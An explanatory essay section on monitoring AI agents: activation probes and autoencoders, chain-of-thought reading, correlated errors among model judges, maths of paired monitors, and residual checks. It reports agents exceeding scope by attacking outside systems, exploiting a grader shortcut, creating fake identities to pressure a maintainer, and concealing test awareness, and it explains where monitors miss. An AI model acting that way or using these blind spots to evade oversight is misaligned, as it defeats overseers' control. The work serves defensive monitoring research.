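Researchers can also translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone, rewarding close reconstructions. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, a finding the researchers supported with other methods.

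A close reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the description may still be false as a reader would understand it, because training does not directly reward accuracy or clarity. Both networks also start as copies of the model they describe, so they may share some of its blind spots.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. As models become more capable, more of their thinking may not appear in their outputs or written reasoning. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that combining activation probes with classifiers can reduce both the cost and the error rate of monitoring for misuse.

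Activations are least helpful when an agent fully accepts a false context. A probe may detect suspicion in an agent that has doubts, but if the agent is convinced that its target is a simulation, its activations should look like those of an agent that is actually in a simulation.

### The written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it. In the incident at OpenAI, one agent acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A monitor that looked for such admissions could have raised an alarm without access to the model's activations.

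A model's written reasoning may be becoming a weaker signal. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An admission in the written reasoning is still a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is less reassuring than it used to be.

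### A different model with its own evidence

A second model can judge whether an action is sensible, but in the earlier comparisons its advantage over stated confidence varied greatly between tasks. Those second models read the same text as the agent, so a monitor also needs evidence from outside that text to detect a false context.

Suppose an agent reads an email saying that a supplier has a new bank account and prepares a payment to it. A monitor that reads only the email may well approve the payment. If it instead checks the account against the signed contract, it can find the discrepancy, even if it is a weaker model than the agent.

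Lu and Bengio describe a design for such a monitor, called Scientist AI. Its central model only makes predictions and is not rewarded in training for their effects on the world. It also keeps claims separate from facts. If a company states that its product is safe, the training data record that the company said so, and the model must estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. Other software then compares the predicted harm of an action with a set limit. The design addresses both false context and wrong aims, but it is only a plan and does not yet show that such a monitor works.

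### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Separate evidence is less useful if both models misread it in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a larger group of 349 models, answering questions that mostly had ten options, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

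Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Among the 71 models, being from the same company added about 2 percentage points to agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. Choosing a monitor from another company therefore doesn't guarantee different errors, particularly if both models are accurate.

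Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct when it matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Suppose a judge is also wrong on half the questions that a model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It would approve 30% of the model's errors, compared with about 17% if it picked at random from three wrong options.

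Raw agreement is a misleading measure, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the level of agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to every option, but a simple case with one definite answer per question shows how it works.

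Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 80 right. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, and on 6 of those 10 they choose the same wrong answer. Observed agreement is 76%. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3 ≈ 65.3%, so κ is about 0.31. An older measure that records only whether each model was right or wrong would also count the four questions with different wrong answers as agreement. The distinction is useful for monitoring because two different wrong answers would at least reveal that the models disagree.

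Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. They also found that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

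*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger overlap in errors on a specialised subject. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

Voting discards the information in disagreement among the models. An alarm that went off whenever any of the 15 models disagreed would miss an error only if all of them gave the same wrong answer, which happened on at most 1.6% of the questions. It would probably also produce many false alarms.

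Forecasting provides a less clear comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of the models' correlation would exist even if their forecasts were excellent. If three models all give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, all three are off by 70 points, even if 70% was the best possible estimate. The human range also comes from other research, so the figures do not compare people and models on the same questions.

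All these studies measured errors in answers or forecasts. Their results suggest that it is risky to assume two models will judge an unwanted action independently, but none of the studies measured how strongly those judgements correlate.

### What correlation does to a pair of monitors

Suppose two monitors each miss a share p of failures, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

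p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

The table gives this share when each monitor misses 10%.

| Correlation between misses | Failures that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |

If two monitors each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, adding the second to the first cuts undetected failures by a factor of ten. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts them by less than half. A much weaker monitor can then be the better choice, because one that misses 40% of failures, but independently of the first, leaves 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% undetected.

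The extra monitor also brings false alarms. If each monitor falsely flags 5% of acceptable actions, an operator who responds to either one will get false alarms on 5% to 10% of those actions.

The independence of two monitors is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody sees the failures that both miss. If each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both catch 855, each catches 45 that the other misses, and 55 escape both. An operator who saw only the 945 detected failures and assumed independence would estimate that about 2 had escaped (45 × 45 / 855).

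Testers can avoid this problem by planting failures, such as false documents or deliberately unauthorised actions, and counting how many get past both monitors. They need to plant many failures. With 20, the chance that none gets past both monitors is 82% if the monitors' misses are independent, and still 32% if the correlation is 0.5. The test also covers only the kinds of failure the testers thought to plant.

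Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about judging whether a whole AI system is safe. Each piece of evidence may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but if the pieces rely on the same assumptions, treating them as independent will make the conclusion overconfident.

### Is there still a use for uncertainty?

Shah and colleagues list uncertainty estimation among the techniques that can strengthen monitoring and their other defences against misalignment. Rabanser and colleagues put more weight on signals that do not come from the agent's own reports, such as a change in how often it calls its tools. They also point out that a monitor built from another agent has the same reliability problems as the agent it monitors, and they consider designing monitors that fail independently of the agent a key challenge.

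These positions are compatible. An agent's low confidence can help an operator decide where to spend extra checks. The monitor can also estimate its own uncertainty and send doubtful cases to a person, which does not require trusting the agent. It is risky to skip checking an action because the agent is highly confident. In the small experiment on false tool results, agents did much better when a review was compulsory than when they could decide whether they needed one. The case for a compulsory check is even stronger for actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments.

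### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

Two thermometers in one tank should agree, so an engineer can check for faults by comparing their readings. An agent's behaviour can't be checked this way because there is no agreed formula for what it should do in every situation.

Rabanser and colleagues explain why even the standard engineering definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions, is hard to apply to agents. People may disagree about what counts as a failure, as when an agent gets the right result in an unsafe way. Nobody can list all the web pages, tools and requests an agent will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. The protection level in satellite navigation relies on a list of faults with a probability for each, but no comparable list exists for an agent's unwanted actions.

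Bowkis and colleagues add that developers cannot safely test an advanced system by putting it where it could do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and activation probes, and infer from the results how the system will behave in real use. If they infer wrongly, they may find out only after a dangerous system is in service.

Training can also make an AI system's faults more likely to be ones its monitor misses. Shah and colleagues caution against using a monitor as a training signal, because the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

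Selection alone can weaken a monitor, even if the model does not learn to hide anything. Suppose a model takes 100 unwanted actions in a test and the monitor catches 90. The developers train against those 90, and 80 of them disappear. The model now takes only 20 unwanted actions, which is an improvement, but the monitor misses 10 of them. Its miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%, although the monitor has not changed.

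This makes wrong aims more like the undetectable attacks on power grids and water networks than like a broken sensor.

### Narrow checks do have something to compare with

Engineers can check whether a file changed or a total matches without a complete theory of good behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success can be verified, from fuzzy ones, where even experts may disagree. For a crisp task, engineers can often write down a relation that should hold and compute a residual from it.

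Suppose an agent reports that it has moved 1,200 customer records from one database to another. The old database has 1,200 fewer records, but the new one has only 1,187 more. The difference of 13 is a residual, like the one for the flow meters in a pipe. Counting has no measurement noise, so the threshold can be zero if nobody else is changing the databases at the same time.

Such checks can also cover side effects. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that must never delete files outside its working directory, and suggest surrounding a large agent with small components that engineers can verify. A monitor for this rule would compare lists of files from before and after the task. For the gym agent, a similar monitor would check whether each changed reservation belonged to the user who made the request. It would have found one that belonged to someone else, even without a rule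 about queue-jumping.

An agent can pass a narrow check despite doing something unwanted that the check does not cover. The grader in OpenAI's security tests checked only whether the secret code was correct, so it would have accepted a code that an agent had calculated using the shortcut. To detect the shortcut, the testers would also have needed a record of whether the agent had exploited the flaw.

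Some unwanted behaviour can be only partly detected by simple measurement. In a test by the AI Security Institute, an agent created fake online identities and pressed a software maintainer to accept harmful code. A monitor could have counted the accounts the agent opened and compared the number with what the task allowed. Deciding whether the agent's messages to the maintainer were misleading takes judgement, and a second model making that judgement may share the agent's errors.
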